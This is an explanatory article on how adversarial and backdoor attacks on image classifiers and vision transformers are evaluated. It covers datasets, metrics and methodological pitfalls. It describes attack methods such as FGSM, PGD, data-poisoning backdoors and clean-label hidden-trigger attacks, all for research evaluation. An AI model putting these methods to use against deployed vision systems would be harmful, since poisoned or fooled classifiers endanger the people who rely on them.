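# Datasets and benchmarks for testing adversarial and backdoor attacks on image classifiers and vision transformers

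## What an attack evaluation measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "panda" or "stop sign". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures. They make mistakes on ordinary photographs, and attackers can also cause mistakes deliberately. One way is to change a picture slightly so that a trained model mislabels it. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Another way is to tamper with the training, usually by adding altered pictures to the training data, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

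Papers on adversarial and backdoor attacks report results as percentages on a named image dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. These percentages also depend on the model, how much the attacker may change, and which images the researchers count. The shared benchmarks RobustBench, for adversarial examples, and BackdoorBench, for backdoors, are meant to keep those choices fixed.

### Image classifiers, CNNs and ViTs

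A colour picture $x$ of 224×224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1. The network computes a score $f(x)_c$ for each class $c$ and predicts the label with the highest score, $C(x) = \arg\max_c f(x)_c$. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the scores fit the correct label $y$ badly.

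For years the standard design for image classifiers was the convolutional neural network (CNN), such as ResNet or VGG. A CNN slides small filters over the image, so each layer combines neighbouring pixels and responds to a shape in the same way wherever it appears. Both properties are part of the design, so the network does not have to learn them.

The vision transformer (ViT) drops most of that built-in structure. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, a design from language processing, and fed it pieces of a picture in place of words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into square patches of side $P$, gives

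$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. For a 224×224 image and 16×16 patches this is 14 rows of 14, or 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map converts into a vector, the patch's token. The model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra "class token" at the front, so 197 tokens enter the network. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, which means that opposite corners of the picture can influence each other from the first layer on. After the last layer the classifier reads its answer from the class token alone.

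ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of vision transformer, with 12 layers, 86 million parameters and 16×16-pixel patches. ViT-L/16 is the "Large" size, with 24 layers and the same patch size. The patch size normally stays the same when the image resolution changes, so either model splits a 224×224 image into 196 patches and a 512×512 image into 1,024.

A ViT has less built-in structure than a CNN, so it has more to learn from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, they scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million images, the ViTs matched or beat the ResNets. ViTs are therefore usually trained on a very large set first (pre-training), then given a new last layer with one output for each class of the task at hand and trained further on the smaller set (fine-tuning). As a result, ViT results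 reported on CIFAR-10 often come from models that have also been trained on millions of other images. For example, a ViT-L/16 that Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, reached 99.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning.

### Adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would push a picture into a label of their choice, and found changes that a human eye could hardly see. Most evaluations now turn the problem round. They fix the size of the change in advance and search for the most damaging one:

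$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The attacker maximises the loss to find $\delta^*$, but the attack succeeds only if $C(x+\delta^*) \neq y$, in which case $x+\delta^*$ is an adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this maximisation the inner part of a larger problem. The outer part is to choose the parameters $\theta$ that keep the worst-case loss low. Training on adversarial examples in this way is called adversarial training, and it is the most common defence.

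The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and it can only be interpreted together with its norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. Digital images usually store each number in steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to eight steps at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing all 150,528 numbers of a 224×224 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12, so a small ℓ∞ budget can allow a change that is large in ℓ2.

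In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, but the ℓ∞ size of the shift stays at $\varepsilon$. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

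Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly from this. It computes how the loss responds to each number in the picture, then moves every number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues favoured, takes many smaller FGSM steps. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back inside before the next one. PGD needs more computation than FGSM and is much stronger.

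### What the attacker wants and knows

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence because without one nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false.

An attack can be untargeted or targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds if $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$, and a targeted attack succeeds if $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a label the attacker chose. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one does for a targeted attack, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

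A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can send images to the model and use the scores or labels it returns. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different model to which the attacker has full access, and tries them on the target. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

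A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true, so Carlini and colleagues consider only the white-box case. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Some defences stop FGSM and PGD only by making the gradients useless, and an attacker who estimates the gradients another way can still find adversarial examples.

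### Backdoors

A typical backdoor attack goes as follows, in the notation of Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger $t$, for example a small coloured square, and a target label $y^*$.
2. The attacker picks $M$ of the $N$ training images and alters each one, replacing $x$ with $\hat{x} = \varphi(x, t)$, where $\varphi$ is the rule that applies the trigger.
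3. In a dirty-label attack the attacker also changes the labels of those images to $y^*$. In a clean-label attack the correct labels stay.
4. The victim trains on the whole set in the normal way, and the model learns to connect the trigger with $y^*$.
5. At test time the attacker puts the trigger on a new picture, and the model outputs $y^*$.

An adversarial example needs access only to the test picture. A backdoor of this kind needs a hand in the training data as well, and NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both. (Attackers can also plant a backdoor through the training code or by editing the parameters.)

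The clean-label variant plants a backdoor using correctly labelled pictures. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used one such method, the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify mountain bikes with a trigger on them as "iPod". The attacker takes a real picture of an iPod and changes it within a small ℓ∞ budget until a clean network's internal features for it are close to those for a mountain bike with the trigger. The picture still looks like an iPod to a person, its label is correct, and no trigger is visible. A model trained on many such pictures learns to associate that region of feature space with "iPod", so it also classifies a bike with the trigger as "iPod", because the bike's features fall in the same region.

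The hidden-trigger attack was tested on ImageNet with 600 altered images for each pair of source and target classes and a trigger of 30×30 pixels. Only the model's last layer was trained, and the results were averaged over ten pairs. A clean ViT-Base scored 79.09% on the validation images. After the attack it scored 79.04%, but it put 61.4% of the triggered source images into the target class. BadNets, an older dirty-label attack that pastes a visible patch and changes the label, left accuracy at 78.79% and succeeded on 69.6%. A victim who checked only ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to suspect either attack.

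### The four measures

Let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ unaltered test images,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

Robust accuracy counts an image only if no allowed change can break it:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\big].$$

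Nobody can check every $\delta$ for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). A weak attack can miss a change that would have fooled the model, so the published figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and can be far too high. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) reports results for a ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 99.1%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.3% under FGSM, 1.2% under PGD and 0.0% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so the FGSM figure mostly reflected the weakness of the attack.

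Papers also use different denominators. The formula above divides by all test images, while Mahmood and colleagues attacked only images that the model had first classified correctly. Their ViT-B/16 had 80.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet and still classified 23.1% of the attacked images correctly under FGSM, which comes to roughly 18.5% of all images.

For a backdoor the main figure is the attack success rate (ASR). If $T$ is the set of test images that receive the trigger,

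$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[C(\varphi(x_i,t)) = y^*\big].$$

The ASR depends on which images are in $T$. Subramanya and colleagues used only validation images of the source class, and ImageNet has 50 per class. Other attacks are meant to work on any image, and for these, $T$ should exclude images that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, on a test set with ten equal classes, a clean model that ignores the trigger would show an ASR of about 10%. Papers on adversarial examples also use ASR for the share of attacked images on which the attacker succeeds. For an untargeted attack on images that the model originally classified correctly, it equals one minus the robust accuracy on those images.

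The poisoning rate is the share of the training images that the attacker has altered:

$$\rho = \frac{M}{N}.$$

Abad and colleagues write the poisoning rate as $\varepsilon$, which is easily confused with the perturbation budget. The rate can make an attack look smaller than it is. The 600 altered images in the ImageNet experiment were about 0.05% of the training set, but all of them had the target label. An average ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so nearly a third of the training images with that label came from the attacker.

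### Four roles for a dataset

"We evaluate on CIFAR-10" is ambiguous, because one paper may use data in four roles. The model learns general features from pre-training data. Training or fine-tuning data is then used to train it for the task, and this is where a backdoor attacker usually places the altered images. Researchers compute robust accuracy or attack success rate (ASR) on a third set, the attacked images. The fourth role is clean data for a defender who needs it, for example to repair a suspect model. Abad and colleagues call it a standard assumption that a backdoor defender has a trusted set of clean images that the model did not see in training.

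Mahmood and colleagues used a common ViT setup for the first three roles, with ImageNet-21k for pre-training, CIFAR-10 for fine-tuning and 1,000 correctly classified images for each attack. A hypothetical experiment on a ViT-B/16 that classifies traffic signs can separate all four roles.

| Role | Dataset in the invented experiment |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | ImageNet-21k |
| Fine-tuning | GTSRB, about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs |
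| Images attacked | 2,000 photographs that the team took on Austrian roads |
| Clean data for the defender | 500 sign photographs from a mapping company |

The attacker pastes a yellow square on 390 of the GTSRB training images and relabels them "speed limit 80", a poisoning rate of 1%. After fine-tuning, the model labels 1,900 of the 2,000 Austrian photographs correctly, so clean accuracy is 95%. One hundred of the photographs show a real 80 sign, so the team adds the yellow square only to the other 1,900. The model labels 1,710 of these "speed limit 80", so the ASR is 90%. In a separate test without the trigger, the team applies PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to all 2,000 photographs. The model labels 40 correctly, so robust accuracy is at most 2%. The defender then fine-tunes the model again on the 500 clean photographs, which lowers the ASR to 20% (380 of 1,900) and clean accuracy to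 93%.

A results table would probably list all of this under "GTSRB". A second team that attacked GTSRB's own test images would likely measure higher clean accuracy, since those images come from the same source as the training set. If the team also gave its defender 5,000 clean GTSRB images instead of 500 from elsewhere, the ASR after the defense might well be lower, even with the same model, trigger and poisoning rate.

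## Which datasets the papers use

Researchers who attack or defend image classifiers take most of their test images from a few public datasets. These seven come up most often.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28×28 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs | 10 | 32×32 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
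| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects, people and scenes | 100 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | Varies, up to 250×250 | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced ImageNet photographs | 200 | 64×64 | 100,000 | 10,000 (validation) |
| ImageNet-1k | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | Varies, often cropped to 224×224 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation) |

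The CIFAR figures come from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, and the GTSRB figures come from that dataset's creators. The other rows use the commonly quoted counts. For Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-1k, the last column shows the number of validation images. The organisers kept the test labels private, so researchers test on the validation set instead.

### What is in the images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, each with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images. The classes do not overlap. For example, "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same total number of images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training and 100 test images.

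Krizhevsky also sorts the 100 classes into 20 superclasses. "Trees", for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. An untargeted attack that makes a classifier label a maple as an oak counts as a full success, so the same success rate can reflect less serious errors on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The mildest mistake on CIFAR-10 is something like labelling a cat as a dog or a car as a truck.

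GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, comes from about ten hours of video of daytime driving in 2010. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) use "track" to mean the sequence of pictures recorded as the car passes a sign. A track has about 5 to 250 pictures, depending on the car's speed and the traffic. They removed tracks with fewer than 30 pictures, then classes with fewer than nine tracks, and kept 30 evenly spaced pictures from each longer track. This reduced 144,769 labelled pictures of 2,416 signs in 70 classes to 51,840 pictures in 43 classes.

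Stallkamp and colleagues put 12,630 of these pictures in the test set. That should leave 39,210 for training, but the official training archive holds 39,209, a harmless difference. They also divided the training pictures into a "basic training set", with half of the whole dataset, and a validation set, with a quarter of it. A team that trains only on the basic set has about 26,000 pictures instead of 39,000, and can still truthfully call its dataset GTSRB.

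GTSRB pictures also vary in size. The signs range from 15×15 to 222×193 pixels. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the dataset, gives a range of 15×15 to 250×250 for whole pictures, which include a border of at least five pixels around the sign. A 15-pixel sign with that border makes a picture about 25 pixels wide, so the lower limit on the website probably describes the sign alone. A standard classifier takes inputs of one size, so each team resizes the pictures to a size it chooses.

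### How many images an attack result rests on

The size of the test set limits how precisely anyone can measure an attack. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin is widest at $p = 50\%$, which gives these figures:

| Images attacked | Example | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One ImageNet class in the validation set | ±13.9 points |
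| 1,000 | Each attack by Mahmood and colleagues | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | The CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 test set | ±1.0 point |
| 50,000 | The whole ImageNet validation set | ±0.4 points |

Two attacks that score 48% and 51% on separate samples of 1,000 images may be equally strong. Testing both on the same 1,000 images usually gives a more precise comparison, because an image that is easy for one attack tends to be easy for the other. This is a good reason to publish the list of attacked images with the result.

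GTSRB does not fit the formula well because its pictures are not independent. At 30 pictures per track, the 12,630 test pictures show about 421 different signs. If an attack works on either nearly all pictures of a sign or nearly none, the test set is more like 421 independent trials than 12,630, and the margin of error at 50% grows from ±0.9 to ±4.8 points. The real margin is probably somewhere in between, since distance, motion blur and lighting change along a track.

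The tracks also matter for backdoor defences that need clean data. Stallkamp and colleagues kept all pictures of one sign on the same side of the split, because otherwise the training and test sets would not be independent. If a team instead sets aside a random 5% of the training pictures for the defender, nearly every picture in the defender's set has close neighbours among the pictures the model trained on. Setting aside whole tracks would avoid this problem.

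The number of classes limits the attacker too. A clean-label backdoor attack with a single target label can alter only images in the target class, so its poisoning rate cannot exceed that class's share of the training set. The ceiling is 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100, 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet and about 0.1% on ImageNet-1k. Abad and colleagues wanted to compare attacks at equal poisoning rates, but on ImageNet-1k the clean-label attack Narcissus could not reach the rates of the dirty-label attacks even with every image in the target class altered. On GTSRB the ceiling depends on the chosen sign, because the classes differ in size. A class needed at least nine tracks, or 270 pictures, to be included in the dataset, which is about 0.5% of the total.

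### What backdoor researchers use

Abad and colleagues also surveyed 181 papers on backdoor defences from nine conferences in computer security, machine learning and computer vision, covering 2018 to 2025. They added two older defences, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because many later papers compare against them. The collection has one paper from 2018, 15 from 2021 and 51 from 2023, and about three quarters of the 181 date from 2023 or later.

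CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset by a clear margin. In their introduction, Abad and colleagues report that over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1k. In their conclusion, they write that 73% were evaluated *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is a narrower claim, because it excludes papers that also report results on other datasets, such as GTSRB or ImageNet-1k.

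Their count of datasets per paper shows that the word "only" in the conclusion is a mistake. The 73% must refer to papers that use MNIST or CIFAR-10, often together with other datasets. They found that three is the usual number of datasets, but a paper that uses only MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both has at most two. If 73% of the papers were like that, at least 36.5% would share the same count, either one or two, and at most 27% could have three, so three could not be the usual number.

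The 73% figure probably understates how much image research depends on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the total also includes defences for text models and other non-image data. Images are the most common domain, and text has received more attention since 2022.

The choice of models is similarly narrow. Most papers test one to three types of model, and ResNets are the most common, followed by VGG networks and then ViTs. Abad and colleagues count relatives such as DeiT and Swin as ViTs. They still describe transformers as largely unexplored in this field, which is consistent with third place if ResNets and VGG networks account for most of the experiments. They also suspect that some defences rely on features of CNNs without their designers noticing, which tests on ResNets alone cannot reveal.

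Papers usually test between one and five attacks. The most common are two from 2017: BadNets, a patch attack, and Blended, which lays a faint second picture over the image. The newest of the five most popular attacks is SIG, which Abad and colleagues date to 2021. It may be older, because the paper they cite for it is about signs of backdoors in a network's weights and did not introduce the attack. The defences most often used for comparison also date from 2021 or earlier. Most of these papers appeared in 2023 or later, so the attacks and defences they most often compare with are several years older.

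Other parts of the evaluation vary more:

- The most common poisoning rates are 1% and 5%. About 10% of the papers use a rate of 20%, and about 5% use 0.5%.
- About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).
- Attack success rate (ASR) appears in about 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences. Clean accuracy appears in only 48% and 39%.
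- Nine of the 183 papers measure how well the attack hides.

Surprisingly few papers report clean accuracy. A defence can bring the ASR to zero by ruining the model, and without clean accuracy a reader cannot tell whether this happened. Papers may omit clean accuracy partly because some defences only detect backdoors and leave the model unchanged, so their papers report detection rates. Abad and colleagues also found that papers give the same measure different names, so any such count is approximate.

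### What adversarial researchers use

In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) review adversarial attacks that use diffusion models, which generate images or text by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. An attacker can steer this process so that the finished picture looks natural but fools a classifier. They screened 154 papers and kept 50, of which 18 attack image classifiers. The rest attack language models or systems that combine images and text, defend against such attacks, or serve as points of comparison.

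ImageNet is a main test set in 13 of the 50 papers. All 13 are about image classifiers, and they make up 72% of the 18 papers on that topic. CIFAR-10 appears in two papers. Some of the attacks target face recognition, so the face datasets CelebA and FFHQ also appear, CelebA in five papers and FFHQ in three.

| | Backdoor defences (Abad and colleagues) | Diffusion attacks (Alotaibi and Ahmed) |
|---|---|---|
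| Papers | 183 | 50, of which 18 attack image classifiers |
| Most common image dataset | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Share using ImageNet | About 20% of all papers | 72% of the 18 |
| Use of the small datasets | Over 73% use MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Two papers use CIFAR-10 |
| Image classifiers most often tested | ResNet, then VGG, then ViT | ResNet (8 papers) and ViT (7 papers) |

These counts support the impression that adversarial work leans towards ImageNet and backdoor work towards smaller images. The support is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because Abad and colleagues counted defences while Alotaibi and Ahmed mostly counted attacks. Diffusion attacks are also an unusual sample. Most of those on images work inside a pre-trained generator such as Stable Diffusion, which attackers favour for its picture quality, and most of that quality would be lost in a 32×32 image. The CIFAR-10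 papers attack purification, a defence that runs each input through a diffusion model to remove any adversarial change. These attacks are partly a test of someone else's defence, so it is natural to run them on a dataset that the defence's designers used.

The diffusion papers target ViTs and ResNets almost equally often. This also fits their use of ImageNet, because ViTs trained on large photographs are easy to obtain. An attacker can therefore add a ViT with little extra work to show that a method works on more than one kind of network.

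Mahmood and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on ViTs with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Subramanya and colleagues used ImageNet for backdoor attacks on ViTs. The datasets in ViT papers therefore do not divide neatly by type of attack, and the training each study required better explains these choices.

### Why the choices differ

An adversarial attack needs a trained model and some images. Running 40 steps of PGD on 1,000 images takes 40,000 forward-backward passes through the network. One epoch of training takes 50,000 such passes on CIFAR-10 and 1.28 million on ImageNet-1k, one per training image. For the same network and input size, the attack therefore takes less computation than a single epoch on CIFAR-10.

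A backdoor study normally has to train a model for every combination it tests. Testing five attacks at four poisoning rates on four architectures requires 80 poisoned models per dataset, before any defence is run. At the 100 epochs BackdoorBench uses for CIFAR-10, training all 80 takes 400 million single-image passes on CIFAR-10 and about 10 billion on ImageNet-1k. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues counted start from a trained model, so researchers have to train poisoned models even when the defence itself needs little compute.

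Small images reduce the data processed in training more for a CNN than for a ViT with a fixed 224×224 input. A 224×224 image contains 49 times as many numbers as a 32×32 one, and ImageNet-1k has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. A CNN that reads CIFAR-10 at its original size therefore processes roughly 1,250 times less data per epoch than one that reads ImageNet-1k at 224×224. The ViT needs the CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224×224, so it processes only about 26 times less.

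The 2,798 successful runs in the experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time. Several ImageNet runs reached a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

Saved models widen the difference. Anyone can download an ImageNet checkpoint (a stored copy of a trained network's parameters) for a ResNet or a ViT and attack it the same day. ImageNet can therefore be more convenient than CIFAR-10 for an adversarial study, since the team may have to fine-tune a ViT on CIFAR-10 first. A backdoor study can start from a clean checkpoint, but the team still has to train the backdoor in. Subramanya and colleagues limited the computation this takes on ImageNet by training only the model's last layer.

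If the computation needed for training is the main reason, adversarial studies that train their own models should also prefer small images. Adversarial training is especially demanding because it runs an attack on every batch of training images. With ten PGD steps per image, each epoch takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues, who made this kind of training popular, used MNIST and CIFAR-10. Dataset size may therefore depend on whether a study trains models, as most backdoor studies do, or only attacks them.

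Researchers also keep using the same datasets so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. Before GTSRB, teams working on traffic signs tested on their own private collections, so nobody could tell which system was best. Stallkamp and colleagues list results of 97% accuracy on six classes, 92.4% on 1,233 pictures of speed limit signs, and up to 95% on 98 British signs.

That reason is strong in backdoor research because most papers compare a new defence with five or six older ones. On CIFAR-10, the older methods already have published results and recommended settings. On a new dataset, the team has to run each method again and choose new settings. Abad and colleagues found that the designers of most defences chose these settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for an unfamiliar case. A team that keeps the old settings on a new dataset may make the older defences look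 worse than they are. About a fifth of the papers in the survey come without source code. For those, a later team must either rebuild the method from its description or copy the published numbers, which are a fair comparison only if the dataset, model and attack settings are the same.

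## Small-image datasets and how ViTs are run on them

CIFAR images are 32×32 pixels and Tiny ImageNet images are 64×64, but a standard ViT takes 224×224 images. Researchers must therefore change either the images or the model, and both choices affect what an attacker can do.

### Why a standard ViT does not fit

A ViT-B/16 would cut a 32×32 image into only four patches, leaving self-attention very little to combine. A ViT with 32×32 patches would receive the whole image as one patch.

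To run a ViT on small images, researchers commonly enlarge them to 224×224, which gives the usual 196 patches. They also use smaller patches. With 4×4 patches, a 32×32 image gives 64 tokens, but each patch holds 48 numbers instead of 768. The pre-trained map from patches to tokens no longer fits, so researchers have to replace it and train again.

The last option is to train a small ViT from scratch. A ViT-Base is large enough to memorise the CIFAR-10 training set. A smaller ViT is less likely to do so, but training from scratch loses the benefit of pre-training.

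Enlarging the images is the easiest option because all the pre-trained weights still fit, except for the last layer, but it adds no detail. Each CIFAR-10 pixel becomes a 7×7 block, so a 16×16 patch covers only about 2.3×2.3 pixels of the original.

### What enlarging does to an attack

The simplest way to enlarge an image is to copy each pixel into a square block. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels this way turns each pixel into a 7×7 block, so the number of values grows 49-fold, from 3,072 to 150,528.

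A paper could accurately report a "3×3 trigger" whether the backdoor attacker adds it before or after the image is enlarged, but the order changes how much of the image it covers. If the attacker adds it to the bottom right corner before enlarging, it grows to 21×21 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. On a ViT-B/16, it then fills the corner patch and extends five pixels into the neighbouring ones, so it touches four of the 196 patches. If the attacker adds it after enlarging, it covers nine of the 256 pixels in one patch, or 0.02% of the image.

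Perturbation budgets change too. If $\delta$ is a change to the small image and $U$ is the copying step, then

$$\|U\delta\|_\infty = \|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|U\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{49\sum_i \delta_i^2} = 7\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is therefore the same at both sizes, but readers can interpret an ℓ2 budget only if the paper states the resolution. Most software enlarges images by bilinear or bicubic interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. Bilinear interpolation can shrink a perturbation's ℓ∞ norm and multiplies its ℓ2 norm by at most seven.

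*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) reports an ℓ2 size of 1.37 on CIFAR-10 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that still causes an error. The paper enlarges its images to 224×224, so this size is probably spread over 150,528 values, a typical change of less than one step of 1/255 per value. If it were instead measured on the original 32×32 images, which have 3,072 values, the typical change would be about six steps.

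It also matters whether the attacker computes the change before or after enlarging. An attacker who works on the enlarged image can set all 49 values in a block separately. This attacker can do everything that the other can, and more, so the best attack after enlarging is at least as strong under the same ℓ∞ budget. To a first approximation, the loss rises by

$$\varepsilon\sum_j \Big|\sum_{k=1}^{49} g_{jk}\Big| \ \text{ (before)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon\sum_j \sum_{k=1}^{49} |g_{jk}| \ \text{ (after)},$$

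where $g_{jk}$ is the gradient of the loss for value $k$ in block $j$. The two are equal only if all the gradients in each block point the same way. If they were independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the attack after enlarging would raise the loss about seven times as much.

Which version is realistic depends on the system under attack. If the system accepts 32×32 files and enlarges them itself, the attacker cannot deliver a pattern that exists only at 224×224.

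### What the papers did

Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) enlarged every image to 224×224 for *MEGATRON*, a clean-label backdoor attack on ViTs. They tested triggers at positions up to (100, 100), which lie outside a 32×32 or 64×64 image, so they must have added the triggers after enlarging the images.

The patch attacks that Sun and colleagues tested also modify the enlarged image. They change four of the 196 patches of a ViT-B/16, or one of the 49 patches of a ViT-B/32, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. In both cases this covers 1,024 pixels, which is about 2% of the enlarged image but as many pixels as in an entire original CIFAR-10 image. An attacker limited to 2% of the original image could change only about 20 pixels. One of the tested attacks, Patch-Fool, cut the ViT-B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.40% to 28.96%.

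Mahmood and colleagues included a ViT-B/32 that reached 98.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 32×32 image would give this model only one patch, which would hardly allow such accuracy, so they must have enlarged the images for it. Their ResNet-56 and ResNet-164 belong to a family designed for 32×32 images. At the same ℓ∞ budget, an attacker therefore probably had 49 times as many values to change on the ViTs as on the ResNets.

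Enlarging images is also common for CNNs. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) enlarged CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images to 224×224 for a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. They describe the CIFAR-10 images as 32×32 and don't mention enlarging them. They used a 3×3 checkerboard as the BadNets trigger but don't say whether they added it before or after enlarging. If they added it afterwards, the trigger covered 1/49 as much of a CIFAR-100 image as of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image.

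Researchers sometimes change the perturbation budget along with the dataset. Sun and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR and 0.06 on Tiny ImageNet. Under FGSM, their ViT-B/16 kept 46.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 22.29% on CIFAR-100 and 19.68% on Tiny ImageNet. Because the budget doubled, the drop from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet cannot be attributed to the images alone.

### Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights

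Researchers can fine-tune a whole pre-trained ViT or freeze everything except a new last layer. Sun and colleagues trained only the last layer, and their ViT-B/16 reached 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 85.87% on CIFAR-100. The ViT-B/16 of Mahmood and colleagues reached 98.9% and 92.8%, which is typical of fine-tuning the whole network, though other settings may explain part of the gap. Freezing also helps the attacker. For ten classes, the new layer of a ViT-Base has 768 × 10 + 10 = 7,690 parameters, so anyone who downloads the public weights already knows the rest of the model's 86 million.

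Much of the accuracy that papers report for ViTs comes from pre-training. Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results show this well because they include BiT models, the large pre-trained ResNets from *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019).

| Model | Type | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ViT | Yes | 94.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | CNN | Yes | 91.8% |
| ResNet-164 | CNN | No | 74.2% |

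The two CNNs are 17.6 points apart, while the pre-trained CNN is only 2.2 points behind the ViT. The BiT model is also much larger than the ResNet-164, so pre-training does not explain the whole gap between the CNNs. Still, comparing a pre-trained ViT with a CNN trained from scratch is a poor way to judge the two designs.

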